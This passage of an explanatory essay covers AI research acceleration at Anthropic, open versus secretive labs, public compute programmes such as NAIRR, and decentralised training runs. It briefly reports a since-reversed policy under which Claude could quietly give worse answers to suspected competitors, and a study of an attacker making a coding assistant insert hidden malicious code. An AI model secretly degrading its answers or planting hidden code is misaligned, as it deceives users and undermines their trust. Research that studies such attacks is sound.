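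METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes this premise about compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which focuses on the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more compute to test their extra ideas. After accounting for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

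Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles progress, with labour responsible for roughly 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If even a tenth of the additional labour came from hiring people, AI's share of the increase would fall just below half. Anthropic could probably afford the extra compute, since Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

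If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument is also much weaker, because a company that added compute alongside labour has not shown that it could manage without the extra compute. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, so figures for its actual spending on experiments would do much to settle the question, but Anthropic considers compute figures too sensitive to publish.

### One large laboratory or several that publish

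The same equation can show what openness might contribute. If λ is 0.5, β is ignored, and each laboratory's research input is its share of all available compute, a single laboratory with all the compute advances at a speed of 1. If four laboratories have a quarter each and keep everything secret, each advances at 0.25^0.5, or 0.5.

If the four laboratories publish everything, each advances at a speed of 0.5 + 1.5*u*, where *u* is the share of the other laboratories' work that is new to it. The speed is 0.5 if all four make the same discoveries, because publication then adds nothing, and 4 × 0.5 = 2 if no two make the same discovery, because each can then use all four sets of results. The four match the single large laboratory if a third of the others' work is new to each, and overtake it if more is.

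Dividing the same compute among four laboratories can double the speed because λ is below 1, so a laboratory with four times the compute makes only twice as many discoveries. The single laboratory might get the same doubling by splitting into four teams that look in different places. Verdon would answer that rival companies are more likely to try different things than teams with the same boss. The illustration supports him only to the extent that this is true.

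The advantage of having several laboratories also shrinks as λ rises:

| λ | One laboratory with all the compute | Each of four secretive laboratories | Four that publish, with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

For any given β, a higher λ makes an explosion more likely but reduces what the world gains by dividing research among open competitors. This is awkward for an accelerationist who wants both openness and an explosion.

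Most importantly, the illustration omits experiments that are too large for a small laboratory. If testing an idea takes half of all the compute, the single laboratory can do it, but none of the four can unless they share machines as well as papers. If such experiments accounted for half of all progress, the four would lose half their speed and could do no better than the single laboratory, even if they duplicated no work. Their most capable finished model would also be smaller, because each could train only on its own machines.

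Real developers are also unequal. Suppose one has 70% of the compute and three others have 10% each. If they all work in secret, the large one advances at 0.84 and the others at 0.32, so the large one has much less to gain from an exchange and could lose its lead by making one. The illustration also leaves out money, although Ball argued in the case of Kimi K3 that giving models away reduces the funds for the next one. It ignores β too, so it does not count the easy ideas that faster research would use up.

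Secrecy is also never complete. Several teams had reasoning models within about four months of OpenAI's announcement of o1, although OpenAI had not published its method. Real closed laboratories therefore probably do better than 0.5 each, so publishing helps less than the table suggests.

### Whether an open-weight model could start an explosion

If experiments need that much compute, open-weight models may pose little danger of starting an intelligence explosion. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the pseudonymous writer danielms (2026) argues that current ones are not intelligent enough to run their own research and cannot work for long enough without help. He adds that laboratories behind the frontier could not use them to start an explosion, because research and training require too much compute. He also says the leading companies' internal models are far ahead, and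 he expects the gap to be widening. He works for a company that serves open-weight models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he wants governments to stop frontier development altogether.

The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders can. In Greenblatt's formula, a group with the same model but a ten-thousandth of both the AI labour and the experiment compute would progress at a ten-thousandth of the speed. If λ were 0.5, it would progress at a hundredth of the speed. That is still far too slow to catch a leader who keeps working, but the group could eventually reach the same point if the leader stopped.

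This argument applies better to hobbyists and university groups than to organizations that already have large clusters, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and several governments. These organizations could use an open-weight model to do AI research on those clusters. Their own models may be nearly as good, in which case an open-weight model would add little, but a government with many chips and no competitive model would gain a great deal.

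The claim is also about current models. In earlier tests, open-weight models were several months behind the best public closed ones, so a model as useful for research as the one Anthropic was using in autumn 2026 could be available to everyone some time in 2027. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the six months of warning assumed in Astral Codex Ten would now bring as much progress as a year did before, so the defenders would be further ahead. But each new open-weight model would also be a larger improvement on the last.

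Better software could also reduce the compute that an explosion needs. In Anthropic's test of weak models supervising stronger ones, AI agents outperformed two human researchers for about $18,000, which many groups could afford. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, as danielms would expect if real progress requires large experiments. If a later result did carry over, his argument would be much weaker.

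His suggestion that the gap is widening rests partly on METR's assessment. Anthropic's speed-up makes a widening gap plausible, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past and with developers in general. Open-weight developers can also use AI to do their research, and they can copy some of the leaders' gains through distillation.

### Hidden danger and concentrated power

The strongest objection to Anthropic's secrecy is that it keeps information from people who have no wish to compete with it. If AI research is speeding up, governments and the public have less time to respond to what comes next, and they cannot see this from released models alone. In August, Anthropic's public account of its speed-up was less alarming than its private one. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get any assessment at all. He wants Congress to read the full version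 and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice a shift in power, and so to restrain the company gaining it. Suppose a rival starts six months behind Anthropic and keeps advancing at the old pace while Anthropic advances twice as fast. After a year, the rival is a year and a half behind, measured at the old pace. If the lead lets Anthropic automate more of its research, the gap grows faster. Chan and colleagues feared that a company in this position could outmanoeuvre everyone who might restrain it.

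The 1.4 estimate for all developers is some evidence that other developers are speeding up too, so power may concentrate in a few companies rather than one. That would be less dangerous, but power would still be far less dispersed than Verdon and Buterin wanted.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that if a research method doubles one company's pace, publishing it could double the pace of every company with a large cluster, including those that spend least on safety. Bostrom feared that a careful leader would then have no time to spare for testing. Anthropic similarly argues that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. In September, Dario Amodei still called on the whole industry to slow down. Clark reproduced a joint statement whose signatories, including Amodei and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, warned that automated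 research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

This reply is a good reason to withhold research methods, but not to be vague about how fast a company is moving or whether it has crossed its own warning line. Disclosing those facts can help rivals a little, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did by showing that large-scale reinforcement learning worked. But other companies now know that having AI do more of their research can speed it up, and franker wording in August would have taught them little more.

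Independent evaluators can tell the public about danger without publishing the methods, if people trust their judgement. METR's agreement helped by letting it disclose both that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on that evidence. But outsiders could not use the evidence to settle Tadepalli's objection, and giving an evaluator access does not spread the power that comes with faster research.

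Anthropic redacted the evidence because it could accelerate other developers. For an accelerationist, who wants the fastest possible progress, that is close to an argument for publishing it. It is less certain that publication would bring the first fully automated AI researcher sooner, because Anthropic's methods, like DeepSeek's, might help followers catch up without advancing the frontier.

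## Public computing programmes for researchers

If Anthropic published its research methods, few universities could test them at full scale, because most lack the computers. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), even the most powerful university-owned supercomputers are orders of magnitude weaker than the largest national and industrial ones. Governments can narrow the gap by paying for computers and letting researchers use them for free. The main American programme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024.

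### How NAIRR hands out computing time

NAIRR is much smaller than its designers wanted. The task force that planned it recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion. Instead, NSF ran the pilot on existing agency funds and company contributions, according to the American Institute of Physics. NAIRR has no central computer, so researchers apply for time on machines at several university computing centres, or for credits to use services from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

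According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), applicants must work in the United States, normally at a university or non-profit organisation, and their project must involve AI. They submit a proposal of less than three pages explaining how much computing they need and why. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee then matches the successful proposals to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months, and those who succeed have a year to use their computing time. They must make their results openly available, so the programme spreads research findings as well as compute. Newcomers can get a smaller allocation in about two weeks to test their software. NAIRR Pilot slides from 2025 report more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects.

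The matching committee includes a representative of every supplier, which could be awkward for researchers investigating a supplier's products. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can therefore hide their proposals from the companies. Companies can also stop contributing resources. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

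NAIRR was due to expire that month, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF says NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by September. In September NSF also gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will run the application website, train researchers and coordinate suppliers. The grant does not cover research or buying machines, according to its listing, Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

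### NAIRR beside a frontier cluster

Dahan and colleagues list five university systems with a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100s or closely related chips. The H100 came out in 2022 and is the usual standard for measuring AI computing power. NAIRR's older Nvidia chips would add roughly a third to the five systems' combined capacity.

Amazon owns one of the world's largest AI data centres, in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. In *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI estimates that in October 2026 the data centre had the computing power of 818,000 H100s and had cost $39.3 billion. NAIRR's newest chips provide 0.17% of that computing power.

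Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 computing operations, for xAI's Grok 4. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, all 1,360 chips together would do about 5.4 × 10^17 operations a second and need 29 years to train Grok 4, while New Carlisle would need 18 days. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve both times. But developers seldom publish their training compute, and newer models have probably used more. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and a run five times as large as Grok 4's would take NAIRR almost 150 years.

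Epoch AI has estimated that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months, NAIRR's newest chips could do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly 60% of the amount used to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

Even this overstates what NAIRR can offer, since no project gets all the chips and the machines also serve other research. For example, ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that two Illinois systems, Delta and DeltaAI, provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on the A100, the H100's predecessor. That equals about 300 A100s running continuously, a small part of the two systems' capacity.

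NAIRR was nominally larger when it started. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated its 2024 capacity as the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from Summit, an ageing government supercomputer due to close that October. The computing time NAIRR had allocated equalled about ten days of all its machines running at full speed. NSF has since added newer chips, but private clusters have grown much faster. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a public programme of fixed size halves relative to it in that time.

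### California, Britain and the European Union

California's plan for CalCompute survived the veto of SB 1047. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, provided no money for machines. It required a group of experts to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provided money.

Britain has bought more computing power than NAIRR offers. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips of the same class as the H100, four times as many as NAIRR lists. The British government said in 2025 that it would expand the programme twentyfold by 2030.

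The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would be far larger, with about 100,000 of the newest AI chips each. Private companies would provide much of the money, and the European Commission wants the sites to be used to train very large models as well as to serve researchers.

The table shows the Grok 4 calculation for each of them. For the task force's plan, the calculation assumes Congress had spent the whole $2.6 billion on machines at New Carlisle's cost of about $48,000 for each H100's worth of computing.

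| Programme or site | Size in H100s | Share of New Carlisle | Time for a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newest chips | 1,360 | 0.17% | 29 years |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 0.7% | 7 years |
| NAIRR at $2.6 billion | About 54,000 | 7% | 9 months |
| One EU gigafactory, as planned | At least 100,000 | At least 12% | 5 months or less |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 100% | 18 days |

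Even the full $2.6 billion would have paid to train only one such model within the nine-month limit, with nothing left for anyone else. A gigafactory could train one in a reasonable time if its operators gave most of the site to that project, but the site would then be doing much the same work as a frontier developer, and ordinary researchers would have to wait.

### Konwinski's research commons

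Advocates of public compute seldom claim that it will match the leading companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can now barely use the systems built on them. If the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive companies, he argues, those companies decide which research happens, a situation he calls a "permissioned frontier".

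Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing model, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a "research commons" that would give independent scientists large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He accepts that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards designs and safety methods that rich companies overlook.

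The history of AI gives him some support. In 2012 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto started the deep-learning boom with an image-recognition program trained on two video-game graphics cards. But the transformer came from Google, and OpenAI had concluded by 2017 that most progress came from running large experiments quickly. Cheap experiments can still produce important ideas, though it may take a large cluster to show that those ideas work.

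Konwinski also compares AI with the internet, which flourished because its designers let anyone build on its protocols. The comparison is a better argument for publishing research than for sharing compute, because someone has to buy every chip in a commons and replace it within a few years.

His safety argument is stronger. He writes that "Safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Outsiders need computing power to do the same for AI models. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 750 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs at least ten H100s to load the model. Few university groups own that many, but ten is less than 1% of NAIRR's newest chips. A public programme can therefore be large enough for studying a frontier model even if it is far too small for training one.

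NAIRR already supports some of this work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR to show how an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert hidden malicious code. Another project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers look at the computations inside large language models. Both kinds of work benefit from open weights, because a supercomputer is little help to researchers who can't get the model. Open weights are also much more useful for this work when researchers have access to public compute.

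### Small sums, the race and safety research

The obvious objection is that these programmes are tiny compared with private AI computing. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. At that rate, OpenAI spends the NAIRR operations centre's five-year budget in about six hours. When Voltage Park joined NAIRR, NSF announced that the company was donating a million H100-hours, which the New Carlisle data centre could use up in an hour and a quarter.

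These comparisons would make NAIRR a failure only if it aimed to compete at the frontier, but they do show that it cannot do much about concentrated power. A programme with one six-hundredth of the computing capacity of one company's site would do little to reassure someone who fears that this company will command millions of AI researchers.

A government could get more from a small budget by concentrating it on a few projects. NSF has put $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, into a project by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build fully open models for science. One well-equipped team can attempt work that hundreds of researchers with small allocations cannot, but fewer people then decide what to try.

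Critics of the AI race, the competition between companies and countries to build the most advanced systems first, worry that public computing programmes could fuel it. NSF promotes NAIRR as a way to keep the United States competitive in the "global AI race", and Bruch connects the operations centre to the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI. NAIRR also requires researchers to share their results, which frontier companies can then exploit with far more compute.

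The effect on the frontier is probably small. Suppose NAIRR's newest chips all belonged to one laboratory and λ, which measures how much extra research helps, is 0.5. The laboratory would make discoveries about 4% as fast as one with all of New Carlisle, since the square root of 1/600 is about 0.04. If everything it published were new to Anthropic, Anthropic would advance about 4% faster. If λ is 1, the gain is below 0.2%. Hundreds of separate teams might find more than one laboratory would, but many of them are not trying to improve frontier models. NSF's other examples include a program that recognises crop pests and another that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

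Training people may affect the race more. NAIRR had supported 6,000 students by spring 2026, and some of them will go on to work for the leading companies. A gigafactory that trained large models would affect the race much more directly, by adding a new competitor.

Others would rather spend the money on safety research. NAIRR provides computing time, not salaries, and some of the most useful safety work needs little compute. METR assessed Anthropic with a small team, and more computing power would not have revealed what Anthropic removed from the assessment. Recent American policy worsens the shortage of money for salaries. Government Executive reports that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes. In July 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal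 research funding would fall in 2027.

But safety researchers who study large models need computing power too, and NAIRR lists interpretability, security and trust among its priorities. NSF could answer most of this objection at little cost by reserving a fixed share of computing time for such work and paying the people who do it.

Public compute also carries less risk of misuse than releasing model weights. NAIRR reviewers read each project's plan before compute is allocated, and NAIRR publishes the project leader's name along with the allocation. A supplier can cut off a user who breaks the rules.

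### Whether accelerationists should object

Prominent accelerationists have said little in public about NAIRR itself. Their clearest statement of support for such programmes is indirect. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed Nvidia's open-weights letter, which included a request for wider access to compute. Dean Ball also recalls accelerationists lobbying for a huge federal data centre.

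Accelerationists have almost no reason to oppose NAIRR on grounds of speed. If Anthropic took over all 1,360 of NAIRR's newest chips, New Carlisle's 18-day training run would finish about 43 minutes sooner. The programme, meanwhile, supports hundreds of teams, any of which might find something the companies have missed. Anyone who shares Verdon's belief in having many independent searchers should want NAIRR to be larger.

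The federal data centre is a harder case. At New Carlisle's cost, $40 billion would buy a cluster of about the same size. While chips are scarce, building it might leave a private developer without them. An accelerationist who thinks one private cluster is the fastest route to a singularity should therefore oppose it. One who wants dispersed power might support it, but would have to trust the government to share the computing power fairly. Verdon's "separation of AI and state" suggests he would not trust the government to do so. Even NAIRR's reviewers judge proposals partly by how well they fit government priorities.

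## Training large models on computers spread across the internet

People who would not trust either a company or a government with a giant data centre can try decentralised training, which means training one model on machines in many places, joined by ordinary internet connections. If this worked for frontier models, small companies and volunteers could pool their chips to build a model that none of them could afford alone. That would suit Goertzel, who wanted AI that no company owns, and Buterin, who wants power dispersed. So far, the largest decentralised run has used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier run that Epoch AI has estimated.

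### Why chips normally sit side by side

Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every weight so the model predicts the text slightly better, and combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips must exchange updates several times a second. Data centres therefore connect them with special cables that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

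A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way over such connections would take about 5,000 years. The model has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending one update and receiving the combined result would take about eight days, and training V3 took roughly 235,000 updates.

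### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found that the sites can talk far less often. The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and the method has five steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, 500 in the main experiment.
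3. It compares its new weights with the ones it started from and sends only the net change.
4. The system averages the changes from all the sites and uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, so changes that the sites keep agreeing on build up.
5. Every site receives the combined update and begins the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two sites finish their 500 steps with it at 0.56 and 0.52. The average change is +0.04, so if nothing carried over from earlier rounds, both sites would restart at 0.54. The sites share their changes once every 500 steps instead of after every step, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

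The copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, so this method is not equivalent to ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Eight workers using DiLoCo reached 15.02, better than the 15.30 that ordinary training reached with the same time and computing. A single worker that took all the steps one after another reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

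Those models were tiny, with at most 400 million weights, and adding sites soon made little difference. With 64 workers the system did eight times as much computing as with eight, but perplexity only fell from 15.02 to 14.96. Ordinary training also gains less and less from larger batches, so DiLoCo does not cause all of that waste. Epoch AI cites later research in which training across eight sites took 1.5 times as much computing as training at one site to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computing needed by 1.5 again, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a single cluster to get the same model.

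### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used DiLoCo to train a much larger model in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 10 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the total is 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 operations. Training INTELLECT-1 took 42 days, whereas Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, could do the same number of operations in about three minutes at the speed assumed earlier.

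Thirty contributors in five countries lent machines, with up to 14 sites working at once. Each site had eight H100s, so these were data-centre machines, not home computers. The sites trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged their changes to the model. Prime Intellect also rounded each number exchanged from 32 bits to 8. Together, the two methods cut traffic by a factor of 400.

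When all the sites were in the United States, an exchange typically took less than two minutes, so the chips were busy 96% of the time. When the sites were spread over three continents, it took almost eight minutes, and the figure fell to 83%. The network handled the loss of one site, but when four of the twelve dropped out together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's LLaMA models from early 2023, which were also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion weights and 46.9% with 13 billion. The decentralised model's score was therefore respectable for its size, but it was closer to that of the smaller LLaMA model and came well over a year later.

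Dividing the work among sites probably reduced efficiency more than waiting for the network did. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, using 14 sites reduces efficiency by a factor of about 1.7. Together with the 17% of time spent waiting, this would make the network about half as efficient as one cluster with the same chips. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for INTELLECT-1, which started with four sites and exchanged changes more often than DiLoCo requires.

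### Covenant-72B and the runs on smaller machines

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest decentralised training run known in late 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

Covenant's sites compressed their changes much more. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The sites saved what they left out and added it to the next round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and exchanged changes in 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time, even though the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1.

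Prime Intellect had approved its contributors, while anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant. The network paid successful participants in the cryptocurrency of Bittensor, the blockchain it ran on, so a stranger might send useless changes to the model or copy someone else's to get the money. A checking program tested samples of the submissions to see whether they made the model better at predicting text. It also compared a submission's results on the text the participant was supposed to have used with its results on other text, to catch people who had not done the work.

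An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training, and at least 70 took part at some point. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, but did worse on some other tests. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that the technique could change who controls AI if it ever caught up with frontier training. He estimated that Covenant had used about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

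Covenant was open to anyone only in a limited sense. DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model, and Covenant required each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos says renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour and almost nobody can join on those terms.

His team split the model itself into 16 parts, each on a single older A100 chip that rents for $1.25 an hour. Each chip does its part of the calculation and passes the intermediate results to the next. This needs much more communication than DiLoCo, but communication grows more slowly than calculation as models get larger. Doubling a model's width doubles the data each part must pass on and quadruples the calculation.

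Cruz's run had 100 billion weights, but it was a demonstration and did not produce a finished model. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The chips averaged about 65% of the speed they would have had in one data centre, or a little over half including the pauses for combining weights. By a common rule, a model of this size needs at least 2 trillion tokens, which would have taken seven years at the network's 9,000 tokens a second. Despite the low rent, the run also got less computing for each dollar than Covenant's participants did, because their B200s each do about seven times as much arithmetic as an A100.

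Pluralis Research made more use of home computers. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The model has 8.6 billion weights, so training took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, less than half of INTELLECT-1's total. The learning curve stayed close to that of a comparable run on computers in one place.

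| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Machines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | Chips busy 83–96% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 separate A100s | About 65% of data-centre speed, before pauses |
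| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | Learning close to a centralised run |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10^26 | xAI's own data centre | The frontier comparison |

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across the internet than the first stage of training. In DeepSeek's method, the model generates many answers to each question, and the machines generating them do not need to communicate with one another. They can also use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected answers from more than 800 machines to improve an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The machines generating answers did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights. Frontier developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning, so scattered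 machines may be able to do a growing share of the work. But Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

### Whether decentralised runs can catch up

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that what was probably Claude Mythos 5 used 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If that is right, it used about 2,700 times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

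Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in five years. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) infers from this that a decentralised network is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China and might win in the end.

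The recent runs do not support that. Covenant-72B came out almost 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished and was eight times as large, which is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. The twentyfold average is high largely because the earliest projects were so small that they were easy to outdo. Two runs by different organisations are a weak basis for a trend, but no known run since March has come near the size that twentyfold growth would imply.

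Bittensor's plans also slipped. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant's successors intended to train a model with a trillion weights in May. In August they released a model with 8.6 billion weights, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. They made it through a competition rather than a joint training run. Each competitor took the best model so far, trained it further in any way they liked, and replaced it if the new version was measurably better. Of 2,163 such challenges, 203 succeeded.

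The winning model has about an eighth as many weights as Covenant-72B but scored higher on MMLU, at 75.3%. Dendrite Holdings has not identified the training data or said whether anyone checked it for leaked test questions, so the score may overstate the model's ability. The competition is still the closest example here to Verdon's many independent searchers. Competitors search for improvements separately and don't pool their chips, so no entry can be larger than one competitor can train.

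A network's potential size depends mostly on how many chips people would contribute. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. But most of the rest was not idle or independent, since five large technology companies owned about 71% of the total.

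Epoch AI looked at two precedents, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A training network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is more than 40 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B but only 4% of that used for Grok 4. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a site capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, six times as many as Grok 4 used. Mining chips can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much money a network can raise if taking part is profitable.

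Jaghouar and colleagues also cite Bitcoin when they argue that pooled machines could one day provide more computing power than any single data centre. But it is hard to find something comparable to bitcoin to pay the people who contribute their machines. INTELLECT-1 depended on sponsors, and Covenant on a cryptocurrency whose price fell by more than 20% within hours when its developers left. If the finished model is free, the network also has to find a way to recover the cost of training it, which is the problem Ball raises.

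Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth will probably not stop larger runs, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It estimates that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Only the upper end of that range would match today's frontier, and the frontier will have advanced by then.

The same techniques can help the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could divide a ten-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites if no single site can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first. But if they spread out, they will have dedicated fibre and far more chips than any group of volunteers, so better methods for training across distant sites would not necessarily narrow the gap between them and volunteers.

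### A network that nobody can shut down

Besides larger models, supporters hope for a route to advanced AI that no company or state can close. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical barrier prevents volunteer training, and later runs support this at moderate scale. *GPT Home*, from Gensyn, a company building a marketplace for computing, adds that researchers could go back to publishing their discoveries if they did not have to recover enormous computing costs.

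In April 2026 Sam Dare, who led the Covenant team, left Bittensor, sold about $10 million of its currency and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a supposedly decentralised system. According to BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, other participants restarted the abandoned networks from the published code. The project therefore survived losing its founders, which a company that kept its code secret might not have done.

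It would be less likely to survive a government determined to shut it down. Covenant's participants exchanged their changes through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare, and a checking program decided whose work counted. Few people own eight B200s, and a government could find the companies that rent them out and freeze their bank accounts. Engineers could replace the storage service, but a network that needs data-centre chips would still depend on whoever controls the data centres. Pluralis-8B is a better example of how to resist a shutdown because it ran mostly on consumer cards, though it was also much smaller.

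Decentralised training need not produce an open-weight model. Covenant published its weights for anyone to use, but in Pluralis' design each participant holds only part of the model, and nobody ever has all the weights. Pluralis wants contributors to own the model together and no one to be able to copy it. This could limit misuse, much as Buterin hoped when he suggested splitting up weights. But people could use the model only while the network kept running, whereas someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it without relying on anyone else.

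Decentralised training does little for an accelerationist who cares only about speed, because any given set of chips would train a model faster in one building. It speeds up frontier progress only if it attracts enough chips that would otherwise sit idle. It appeals mainly to accelerationists who, like Verdon, would accept some delay to avoid a single point of failure.

### What it does to limits on compute

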